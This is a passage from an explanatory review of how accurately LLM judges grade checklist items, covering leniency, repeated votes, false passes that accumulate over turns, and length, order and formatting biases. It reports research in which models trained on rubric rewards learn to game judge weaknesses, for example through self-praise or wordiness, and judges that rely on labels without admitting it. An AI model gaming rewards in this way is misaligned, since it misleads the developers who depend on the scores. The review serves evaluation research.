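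A judge's rank also depended on the material. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was best on reports and GPT-5.4 was best on coding. Within coding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on items about planning but 72.1 on items about tool use. Peng and colleagues ran the commercial judges in April and May 2026, and newer models may do better.

One of the two main types of mistake the judges made was passing an item that the output met only in part. For example, one item required a table row to give a study's title, a statistical test and a finding about industry diversification. The judge passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead.

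In the opposite type of error, the judge required something the item didn't. For example, one report met an item by describing filters that stop a coding tool from suggesting text copied from public code. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the item as unmet because the report did not explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard.

In a condensed example of partial satisfaction from the paper, an assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal passwords or similar secrets and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a secret key, the assistant refuses and cites the rule. The checklist item is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions. The judge marks it as met because the assistant kept the key secret, even though it revealed the rule.

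Both mistakes could easily occur with hidden requirements. A judge might decide that the nine generic tips identify campus resources, or fail an assistant that asked about price bands because it never used the word "budget".

Judges are not consistently too strict or too lenient. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding sessions, where it often treated optional conditions as required, but it tended to accept partial answers on reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was strict on reports and more lenient on coding. Testers therefore can't assume that a judge that is strict on one benchmark will be strict on another.

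### Strict prompts, several items per call and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues also tested common ways to make judges more accurate or cheaper, on six judges and a fifth of the items. The strict prompt told the judge to pass an item only if the output met it explicitly and completely. The lenient prompt told it to accept equivalent wording. For repeated votes, the same judge graded an item several times and the majority verdict counted. The table shows the range of changes in balanced accuracy, in percentage points.

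| Change | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient prompt | −2.5 to +2.4 | −8.1 to +1.8 |
| Strict prompt | −4.0 to +1.0 | −9.2 to +11.8 |
| Three votes | −0.2 to +0.9 | +0.4 to +3.3 |
| Five votes | −0.1 to +1.1 | −0.1 to +4.3 |
| Nine votes | +0.3 to +0.9 | −3.6 to +4.0 |

Neither prompt was better for every judge. On coding, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. This may be because a strict prompt turns borderline passes into fails, which helps a judge that passes too many items and harms one that already fails too many. It helps to check which way a judge errs before changing its prompt.

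The exact figures for coding are uncertain. A fifth of the coding items is about 170, and about 17% of coding items are unmet, which leaves roughly 30 unmet items across four equally weighted categories. In a small category, one changed verdict could shift a judge's overall score by several points.

**Several items per call.** Putting several items in one prompt saves money because the judge reads the text only once. On reports, four items per call changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. On coding sessions, it made every judge less accurate, and Kimi K2.6 lost 31 points with four items per call and 20 with two.

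Text length probably explains much of this difference. Nolan and Burke gave their models a list of all 55 items on what the student elicited and still got a kappa of 0.89. When Holderried and colleagues asked an older model about every topic at once, it scrambled or left out topics, but asking about eight at a time worked well. Their interviews were short, with a median of 18 questions and answers. For a conversation of that length, a tester can probably grade several items together, but should first compare the results with those from grading one item per call on a sample.

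**Repeated votes.** If a judge is right about an item with probability *p* each time, and its votes are independent, the majority of three votes is right with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking the majority of three independent judgments raises accuracy from 80% to about 90% on an item that the judge usually gets right. On an item that the judge gets right only 40% of the time, it lowers accuracy to about 35%. Voting therefore reduces occasional random errors but makes results worse on items where the judge is usually wrong.

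GPT-OSS-120B shows both effects on coding. It was right in most of nine runs on 80.2% of the items and wrong in most runs on the other 19.8%. A single vote was right on 10.5% of those harder items, but the majority of nine votes was, by definition, wrong on all of them. Its balanced accuracy rose slightly with three votes and was 3.6 points lower with nine than with one. Peng and colleagues suggest three to five votes as a starting point. A panel of different judges might correct some errors that one judge makes every time, if the judges don't share them.

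### Items that the test sets leave out

These accuracy figures partly depend on which items the researchers kept. To keep MultiChallenge's questions within the ability of current judges, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues say they left out examples whose questions were too hard for any leading model to grade, and they keep those examples private. The 94% agreement is therefore for items chosen partly because a judge could grade them. They don't say how many examples they left out, so readers can't tell how much lower the agreement would be with those examples included.

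RuVerBench's filter removed items that depended on subjective preference or missing information, or that combined several independent conditions. For example, it removed requirements to use "the most up-to-date information" unless the task specified a date or source. The filter removed 6% of items as ambiguous or unverifiable. If a judge is right on 94% of the remaining items and half of that 6%, its accuracy on the full set would be about 91%, only about 3 points lower.

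It could be much larger for hidden requirements. People wrote RuVerBench's original items carefully, whereas a language model wrote InfoQuest's, some of which are compound or vague. If 30% of a checklist's items were compound or vague, and the judge agreed with people on 60% of those and 94% of the rest, overall agreement would be 84%.

Judges seem to be less accurate when the disputed items stay in. HealthBench kept them and reports a macro F1 of 0.709, far below the 0.88 to 0.94 that Gosai and colleagues report. But HealthBench also used an older judge than most in this section and compared it with individual physicians rather than settled labels, so the disputed items explain only part of the gap.

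Filtering out unclear items, as RuVerBench does, is good practice for a benchmark as well as for a test of judges. If the tester removed them only from the validation study and left them in the scored checklist, the study would overstate the judge's accuracy on the benchmark.

### From reports and code to dialogue

RuVerBench's coding results probably understate how accurately judges would decide items in most hidden-requirement conversations, which are much shorter than coding sessions. MultiChallenge's conversations average about 1,200 words, compared with roughly 37,000 for a coding session. The research reports are closer in length to those conversations, and the best judges scored between 91 and 95 on them.

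Unlike a judge of reports, a judge of dialogue also has to track who said what and when. An assistant deserves credit for learning the user's budget by asking, but not if the user volunteered it. In a report, how the author found a fact usually doesn't matter. RuVerBench's judges also don't receive a hidden user profile, so the results can't show whether a judge with one would mistakenly treat a vague reply as addressing the user's circumstances.

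The medical interviews test whether a judge can recognize a question, but medical students ask much plainer questions than chat assistants. In Holderried and colleagues' study, the median question was six words long, and only 3.3% of messages asked more than one thing. A chat assistant might put one relevant question in the middle of nine tips. The 95% agreement on what students elicited is therefore probably higher than we should expect for chat assistants, even with a newer judge.

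The type of item may matter more than the choice among the leading judges. If an assistant met 20% of its checklist, a judge with the error rates that Nolan and Burke's results imply for elicited facts would score it at about 23%. With the error rates for what students told patients, the judge would score it at about 42%.

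## Passing requirements that were not met

A lenient judge, meaning one with low specificity, can still have high accuracy if assistants meet most of their requirements. But assistants often miss hidden requirements, which gives the judge more chances to pass something it should fail. Some benchmarks add to those chances by checking each requirement again after every turn.

### Fourteen judges and 366 faulty programs

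In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how leniently language models judge feedback on computer programs. Fourteen models each commented on 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. All 14 then judged every model's comments as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, almost 6,000 in total, and found about 7.6% of them invalid. Most invalid comments suggested something incorrect, and the rest referred to code not in the student's program.

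Most of the judges recognized more than 96% of the valid comments but less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, recognizing the highest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but the lowest share of valid ones (83.8%).

The first two columns of the table show these rates. The last two are calculated from them and show the accuracy each judge would have on these comments and the score it would give an assistant that met only 20% of its checklist.

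| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy on the comments | Score for an assistant that met 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 100% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Typical judge | 96% | 25% | 91% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 82% | 54% |
| Four-vote veto | 95.5% | 30.9% | 91% | 74% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the least accurate judge in the table, but it would come closest to the weak assistant's real score.

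Jain and colleagues tried to get stricter judgments from lenient models by using a four-vote veto. All 14 models vote on each comment, and four "invalid" votes are enough to reject it. The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for an ordinary majority vote. It was also more robust to missing votes, which were common because 9.7% of the judges' outputs were malformed or did not match the comments.

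With the veto, the estimated share of valid comments was within 2.8 percentage points of the truth for all six models, even though the veto let through 69% of the invalid comments. Because so few comments were invalid, the veto wrongly passed only about 5% of all comments. It wrongly rejected about 4%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. They would not cancel out for an assistant that failed most of its items, as the last column shows. The researchers also needed human labels to find out that four was the best number of votes.

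A stricter veto would not have solved the problem either. Even a single-vote veto would have let through more than a quarter of the invalid comments, because all 14 judges missed them. It would also have rejected up to 42% of the valid comments, because the judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of them.

These judges are now old models, and their task was unlike grading a dialogue. A judge had to work out what the student's program did and whether the suggested fix would help before it could reject a comment, whereas it can tell whether an assistant asked about a budget just by reading the dialogue. The models in Nolan and Burke's medical interviews made few false passes on items of that kind.

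The prompt may also have made the judges more lenient, because the only verdict shown in its worked example is "valid". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested how such examples affect a judge of answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples in the prompt were acceptances, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did. When the examples were skewed equally far towards rejections, its acceptance rate was close to that of people. This is a reason to include plenty of failed items when putting examples in a judge's prompt.

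### Newer judges can be lenient or strict

Leniency persists in newer models. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Most were lenient, while a smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, was strict. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one for the strongest. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, which is similar to crediting an assistant that has uncovered only part of a requirement.

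Judges do much better when they have a reference answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions using the correct answers. The models were 96.5% accurate on average. More detailed prompts hardly changed their accuracy but lowered their leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points.

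Those changes involve few verdicts, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. A judge with 96.5% accuracy makes about 21 errors on 600 answers, so a change of 28.9 percentage points is about six verdicts. For 553 of the answers, at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting agreed, and the researchers treated the agreed verdict as correct. The study would therefore miss errors that nearly all the judges share.

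Other judges are too strict. Peng and colleagues found that some fail an output for lacking something the item never required. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how strictly judges score essays. On one set of English essays, two trained human raters differed in average strictness by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' spread was 15% to 33%. Replacing one judge with another could therefore change every assistant's score even if the assistants stayed the same.

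Some lenient judges notice the problem but pass the answer anyway. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which a judge named the key error in a student's mathematical solution and still gave the solution too many points. A better model might not fix this, because the judge had already found the error. The tester could have the judge report on each part of the requirement separately and let a program work out the verdict.

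### How false passes add up over turns

A small false-pass rate can have a large effect if the judge checks the same item repeatedly and the benchmark keeps every pass. Let *f* be the chance that one check passes an unmet item, and *n* the number of checks. If the errors are independent, the chance that the item passes at least once is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a 5% false-pass rate per turn, the chance that an unmet item passes at least once in ten turns is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If an assistant has met none of the five items on its checklist, two of them will pass on average. The chance per item is about 10% with a false-pass rate of 1%, and 65% with a rate of 10%.

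InfoQuest's scoring implies that an item stays passed once the assistant has satisfied it, although the paper does not say so outright. The paper's ideal of one question per turn also suggests this, because if earlier passes expired, the assistant's fifth message would have to satisfy all five items by itself. Readers can check this in the released conversations.

Kept passes also make assistants look more alike. Suppose one assistant actually meets four items and another meets two, and both conversations last ten turns. With a 5% false-pass rate and no other errors, their average scores would be 4.4 and 3.2, which shrinks the gap from two items to 1.2. The weaker assistant gains more because it has more unmet items that the judge can pass by mistake.

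The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent from one check to the next. This is unrealistic if the assistant sends similar lists of tips every turn, because a judge that correctly rejects the first list will probably reject the others too. Errors then concentrate on a few items that the judge tends to pass, and fewer items pass overall than the calculation predicts.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a beta-binomial model to describe correlated errors among several judges voting on the same answer. The same model works for one judge that checks an item repeatedly. It gives each unmet item its own false-pass rate, drawn from a beta distribution with an average of *f*. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors on two checks of the same item, the distribution has the parameters:

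α = f(1/ρ − 1)

β = (1 − f)(1/ρ − 1)

The chance that an item gets through all *n* checks without a false pass is then:

[β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + n − 1) / (α + β + n − 1)]

The table shows the results for a 5% false-pass rate and ten turns.

| Correlation between checks | Chance that an unmet item passes | Average false passes among five unmet items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.0 |
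| 0.1 | 30% | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.25 |

Even with a correlation of 0.3, ten checks produce four times as many false passes as one. Correlation between different items in the same conversation leaves the average number of false passes unchanged, but causes some conversations to have several and others none.

The false-pass rate may also rise during a conversation. InfoQuest's simulated user steers a struggling assistant towards the requirements it hasn't yet met, so later replies are more likely to touch on a hidden requirement without addressing it properly. Such replies are probably harder to judge than the generic tips at the start.

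In the 30-turn test of Falcon3-7B, the average score levelled off below five, but this does not rule out a 5% false-pass rate. The assistant averaged 4.03 items in the ordinary ten-turn test. If it had met no further items, independent false passes at that rate would have raised its average to about 4.65 by turn 30. By then the score would have been rising by less than 0.02 items per turn, which could easily look like a plateau.

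The simplest remedy is to grade the finished conversation once, so that each unmet item has only one chance to pass. Rescoring the whole conversation after every turn, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues do, also keeps wrong passes from building up. If their judge wrongly passes an item and then fails it on the next turn, the assistant gains a point and loses it again. The rewards add up to the latest score, so only errors in the last check remain.

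A benchmark that needs to stop early can keep its turn-by-turn checks but confirm each new pass with a second check that reads the whole conversation. If both checks had a 5% false-pass rate and independent errors, an unmet requirement would have about a 2.5% chance of passing at some point in ten turns. The real improvement would be smaller, because two checks by the same model tend to make the same mistakes. The second check will also reject some correct passes.

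### When a model trains on the verdicts

Developers also use checklist verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the judge wrongly passes a certain kind of answer, the model learns to produce more of it. The judge's false-pass rate can therefore be much higher after training than before.

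De Oliveira and colleagues suggest using data from InfoQuest to improve models. If the judge accepted generic tips as meeting hidden requirements, a model trained on this data could learn to mention cheap, quick and beginner-friendly options in every reply instead of asking the user questions.

Most published experiments on checklist rewards use single answers to medical and scientific questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, they looked at the items the model had newly passed and counted a pass as wrong if three leading models all rejected it. The table gives the share of wrong passes, weighted by each item's importance.

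| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, false passes made up only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the medical answers. The share was much higher among newly passed items because training favours whatever raises the score, including the judge's mistakes. The three leading models could be wrong too, but a separate test on HealthBench supports the result. The model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

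Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with Qwen3-8B. On medical questions, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A constant difference in strictness between the judges would not make one score rise while the other fell.

Their remedy is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of each checklist at every training step, so that the model cannot rely on the same items every time. This helped only partly. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the items ignored, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy. It might help less with hidden requirements, because if one list of generic tips passes all five items, it will also pass whichever items remain.

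In both studies, the researchers had to infer the judge's weaknesses from its disagreements with stronger models. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known weaknesses instead. They gave a model extra reward for one irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer or using certain words. The model learned to exploit the feature in six of eight experiments, after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to learn this sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones.

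Ordinary training on medical questions raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but when self-praise earned a bonus, the score fell to 36.1, lower than before training. The bonus was large and deliberate, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit such a weakness, but not how quickly it would learn to exploit a subtler one.

A more accurate judge cannot make up for requirements missing from the checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. When given the checklist, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

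About 90% of the checklists' weight was on items that reward an answer for including something. All ten items in InfoQuest's two printed checklists also reward the assistant for asking, suggesting or considering something, and none penalizes it for asking too many questions or sending long lists. A model trained on such checklists could become tiresome to talk to even if every verdict were correct.

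Developers can watch for these problems by having people or a stronger judge regularly grade a sample of conversations during training. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. They show the model the checklist, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the checklist. That likelihood closely tracked the score from the three leading models and peaked at about the same time, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

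### Asking the judge for evidence

Requiring the judge to quote its evidence for each pass, and having a program check the quotation, can reduce false passes. Liu and colleagues did this in their history-taking system.

They removed the credit whenever the check failed. *SoK* (2026), a study of how to grade law exams and other legal answers, recommends treating a failed check as a fault in the system and never as a reason to deduct points. That approach is fairer for a benchmark, because the assistant may have asked the right question even if the judge misquoted it. The tester can run the judge again and send the item to a person if the second quotation also fails.

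A real quotation can still be bad evidence. A judge could pass the item on campus resources by accurately quoting the tip about support groups. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 wrong passes by cause:

| Cause | Share of wrong passes | Example for the laptop buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer met only one part of an item with several parts | 32.9% | The item requires questions about use and budget, and the assistant asks only about use |
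| The answer was on the right topic but did not make the required point | 21.1% | The assistant says that good laptops exist at every price |
| The judge inferred something that the answer never stated | 17.9% | The assistant recommends a cheap laptop, and the judge assumes that it asked about money |

In the first two cases, the judge could quote something relevant, so checking that the quotation exists would not catch the mistake. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds occurred in similar proportions for both.

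A dialogue benchmark can make the check stricter. If an item requires the assistant to ask about a fact, the judge should quote a question from one of the assistant's messages, sent before the user reveals the fact, so that the assistant gets no credit when the user volunteers it. If an item requires the assistant to learn something, the judge should quote both the question and the user's reply. A program can check who sent each message and in what order, but a person or a second judge still has to decide whether the question was about the right thing.

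Letting the judge answer "insufficient evidence" helps if it is passing items because it has to choose between yes and no, but not if the judge rates the generic tips as good enough. In turn-by-turn grading, an abstention is fairly harmless because the item stays open and the assistant can try again. If the option halved a 5% per-turn false-pass rate, the chance of at least one false pass over ten turns would fall from 40% to 22%, assuming independent errors. The judge might also abstain on items that the assistant had met, so the tester should measure sensitivity with and without the option.

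Mahmoud and colleagues told the judge in their grading prompt to pass an item only if the answer met every part of it, but partly met items were still the most common cause of wrong passes. Splitting compound items so that the judge grades each part separately would prevent that mistake more directly.

### Testing the judge with known failures

A tester can also measure leniency by writing or editing conversations so that the assistant certainly fails an item. These seeded failures need little human grading, because the correct verdict is known in advance. They are especially useful for a strong assistant, whose own conversations may contain very few failures. Here are some for the item "Did the assistant ask about the user's budget?":

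| Seeded failure | Mistake that it tests for |
|---|---|
| The tester deletes the budget question and the user's answer | The judge imagines a question |
| The assistant says that good laptops exist for every budget | The judge accepts a mention of the topic |
| The user volunteers the 600-euro limit | The judge credits the assistant for what the user revealed |
| The assistant asks how much storage the user needs | The judge accepts a related question |

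Each seeded failure should have a nearly identical counterpart in which the assistant does ask about the budget. Otherwise, a judge that fails every conversation would get a perfect score. The tester should also read the edited conversations, because deleting a question can leave a later message that refers to it.

Even a 1% false-pass rate matters if false passes accumulate over ten turns, and the tester needs many seeded failures to detect it. A judge with that rate would evaluate 300 independent seeded failures without an error only about 5% of the time. Ten versions of the same conversation are not ten independent tests, since the judge may make the same mistake on all of them.

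There is little research on this kind of test so far. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites benchmarks that test automatically written checklists with deceptive answers to impossible tasks. These are similar, but they test the checklist as much as the judge. Seeded failures can also be easier to spot than real ones, so good results do not prove that a judge is strict enough. Bad results are more informative, because a judge that passes an obvious failure will probably pass subtler ones too. If a model is training on the verdicts, the tester should keep adding new failures based on the model's latest high-scoring conversations, because the model may have found a weakness that the original set does not cover.

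## Effects of answer length, option order and other irrelevant features

A judge's verdict should depend only on whether the assistant met the checklist item, but it may also depend on how long the reply is, how confident it sounds or which answer option comes first in the prompt. Assistants' replies differ in length and tone, so the effects of these two features can change the assistants' ranking as well as their scores.

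Most of the evidence comes from tasks in which the judge chooses the better of two answers, where these effects tend to be stronger than in checklist grading.

### Conflicting results on length

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that judges could prefer needlessly long answers, but newer results seem to contradict each other. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the judge's choice on 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which suggests that length hardly matters any more.

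In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five of the same judges on 50 pairs of answers, where one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one.

| Judge | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) | Net preference for the longer answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
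| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

With only 50 pairs, the margin of error can be almost 0.3, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 may have no preference. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly prefer longer answers, although their correlations are close to zero.

MT-Bench answers vary in quality as well as length, so a preference for length can go undetected if the longer answers are worse in other respects. Soumik's pairs avoid this problem by keeping quality the same.

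The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of around 0.02 in either direction, even if length had no effect. All the judges saw the same pairs, so their correlations could all be this small by luck. The calculation could also be the cause, because the researchers showed each pair in both orders, and pooling the two orders without reversing the length difference would cancel out a real preference for length. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that the problem is solved, since they used a single prompt and switched off or limited the reasoning of models that reason before answering.

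*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured the effect of adding a fixed, generic piece of padding. It used LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which the worse answer often looks attractive. Verbosity bias, apparently the share of verdicts that changed, was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B chose the right answer in only 46% of the pairs before any padding, so many of its verdicts may have been unstable enough for any change to the text to flip them.

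*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* allows for fragile verdicts by sending the original prompt twice:

excess = share of verdicts that change after padding − share that change when the same prompt is repeated

It also pads the better answer in one test and the worse answer in another. A judge that penalizes padding looks perfectly robust if only the worse answer is padded, because its verdicts stay correct. When the better answer was padded, all five of the 2026 judges tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had an excess clearly above 5%. These judges penalize padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded it. Some of the penalty may be deserved, since padding makes an answer less clear.

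*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested InfoQuest's judge, Selene 1 Mini, by having a model shorten the better answer in each pair and lengthen the worse one. Selene then misjudged 23.9% of the pairs it had originally judged correctly, compared with 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test cannot show whether a judge penalizes padding, because only the worse answers got longer.

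Length still affects some judges, but not always in the same direction, so a tester can't assume that a new judge will favour long replies.

### Why a long reply can pass more checklist items

On a checklist, extra topics probably matter more than padding. Each additional tip in a generic reply is another chance to match an item, and de Oliveira and colleagues noticed that some long InfoQuest messages satisfied several items at once. The extra passes can come about in three ways:

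- **Real coverage.** The longer reply includes a question about the student's timetable that the shorter one left out.
- **Loose reading.** The longer reply suggests support groups, and the judge counts this as identifying campus resources.
- **A badly chosen item.** The longer reply suggests free events, which literally meets the item about budget-friendly solutions. The assistant never asked about money, but the item doesn't require it to.

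In easy cases, judges can tell when a longer answer is more complete. Soumik also made 25 pairs in which one answer was cut short, and the five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. But a list that mentions a requirement without meeting it is much harder to judge than an answer that stops halfway.

An experiment on InfoQuest's opening messages could separate the three explanations. Any advice in a first reply that fits the hidden setting is a guess. The tester prepares three versions of each reply:

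1. The short version has one tip and one question.
2. The padded version repeats the same content in other words until it is as long as the broad version.
3. The broad version adds eight more tips, some of which end in a question.

The judge grades every version on the full checklist. People who cannot see its verdicts then decide whether the reply meets each item as written and whether it asks about the fact behind the item. The table sorts the items that the judge fails in the short version but passes in the broad one.

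| Meets the item as written | Asks about the fact | Reason for the extra pass |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Real coverage |
| Yes | No | The item should have required a question |
| No | Yes or no | Loose reading |

The second row applies only if the benchmark is meant to test whether assistants ask. If an item is meant to test advice, meeting it as written counts as real coverage.

The padded version tests the effect of length alone. It adds no information, so the judge should pass the same items as in the short version.

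Suppose the judge passes 40 extra items in the broad version, and people attribute 8 to real coverage, 20 to badly chosen items and 12 to the judge reading too loosely. A better judge could remove at most 12 of those passes, while rewriting the checklist could remove 20. If the judge also passes 3 extra items in the padded version, length alone explains only a few of the errors.

If people have already graded a set of ordinary conversations, the tester can get a rougher answer without writing new replies, by fitting a logistic regression:

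log odds that the judge passes an item = a + b × (1 if people pass it, otherwise 0) + c × ln(length of the reply)

If *c* is above zero, the judge passes longer replies more often even when the human verdict is the same. Doubling the length multiplies the odds of a pass by 2ᶜ, so a *c* of 0.5 would raise them by about 41%. The regression can't show that length is the cause, because long replies may also contain more borderline advice.

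### The order of the answer options

Even when a judge grades a single conversation, its prompt lists the possible verdicts in some order. To measure how strongly judges favour the top or bottom of the list, Xu and colleagues had six open models rate stories, news summaries and chat answers. They rearranged the list of scores so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge that ignored the order would then choose each of the five positions 20% of the time.

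On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often, 28% of the time compared with 17% for the last. GPT-OSS-120B's choices were close to even.

Their test with only two score options is the closest to a yes/no item. It measures the bias with Cramér's V, which for two options simplifies to:

V = |2p − 1|

Here *p* is the share of choices that fall on the first option. V was 0.172 for Gemma-3-27B, so it chose its favoured position about 59% of the time. Each text appeared equally often with the options in either order, so a judge that always gave a text the same score regardless of order would have a V of 0. The order of the options therefore decided Gemma-3-27B's score for at least 17% of the texts. For GPT-OSS-20B, the least biased judge in this test, it did so for at least 3.5%.

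Five of the six judges were more biased by option order with two options than with three or five. This is a concern for yes-or-no checklists, but the options tested were descriptions of good and bad writing. Order should have less effect when the question is whether an assistant asked about a budget.

Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Repeating the grading with the options in different orders and averaging the scores was more useful. Using three different orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with human ratings that ten orders gave, while repeating one order ten times gave 8%.

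A yes/no item has only two option orders, so the tester can run it once with "yes or no" in the prompt and once with "no or yes", then have a person review any item whose verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of model calls, so it makes sense to try it on a sample first.

### The order of items and the place of the evidence

When one prompt asks for several ratings, their order can also affect the scores. Xu and colleagues asked judges to rate six qualities of a story, or four qualities of a summary, in a single prompt, and varied the order in which the qualities were listed. Position had a statistically significant effect on the score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and quality. The average gap in score between a quality's best and worst positions was 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the material, and the largest gap was 0.8.

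InfoQuest avoids this problem because its judge decides each item separately. A tester who grades items in batches to save money can shuffle them for each conversation so that no item is always in an unfavorable position. Individual verdicts may still be wrong.

None of these experiments varied where in a conversation the evidence appears. A judge has more places to look in a longer text, and the *ToolTurns* judge sometimes looked in the wrong one. To test whether position matters, one could write a ten-turn conversation in which the assistant asks about the budget, the student answers, and the other turns cover unrelated matters such as screen size and colour. Three versions would put the budget exchange at the beginning, middle and end, and the judge should pass the item in all three.

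The tester can run the same test within a single message by putting the budget question before, among or after the nine tips. A judge that misses the question when it is among the tips would underrate assistants that ask in passing. As with the seeded failures, the tester should also include versions in which the assistant mentions budgets without asking about them.

### Confident tone and formatting

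Selene is especially sensitive to how confident an answer sounds. Zhou and colleagues rewrote pairs of answers so that the better one sounded hesitant and the worse one sounded certain. After the rewrite, 43.8% of Selene's originally correct verdicts became wrong, compared with between 5.9% and 11.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In this study, models trained for grading were generally easier to mislead than large general-purpose models.

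An assistant can also confidently claim to have been thorough. To test whether this affects the judge, the tester could add one sentence to the nine generic tips: "I have taken your budget, timetable and background into account." The assistant knows none of these things, so the judge should not pass any more items than it did without the sentence. The judge is most likely to wrongly pass items about whether the assistant "considered" something.

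Formatting had an even larger effect on Selene. When only the worse answer had attractive formatting, 47.9% of Selene's correct verdicts became wrong. Soumik showed five judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown, which produces headings, bullet points and bold text. Four strongly preferred the markdown version, with net preferences between +0.40 and +0.76, while GPT-4o's was only +0.10.

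To test whether the judges preferred markdown because it is easier to read, two people judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four judges. Assistants often format generic tips as a list, so a preference for formatting could make judges even more lenient toward those tips. A tester can check this by removing the formatting from some saved conversations and judging them again.

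### Labels, and whether judges admit to using them

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges react to invented information about who wrote an answer and when. Six older models compared 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of stories. The researchers added a label after each answer, stating, for example, that a human expert had written it or that it dated from 1950. They then swapped the two labels and measured how much the judge's choices shifted. They also counted how often the judge mentioned the label in its written justification.

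| Labels | Judge | Material | Shift towards the first label, in percentage points | Justifications that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated or uneducated author | Qwen3-235B | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Human or language model | Gemma-3-27B | Stories | 45 | 1.5% |
| Written in 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o | Explanations | 30 | 0% |
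| Expert or unknown source | GPT-4o | Explanations | 18 | 0% |
| Black or white author | Qwen3-235B | Explanations | −3 | 46% |

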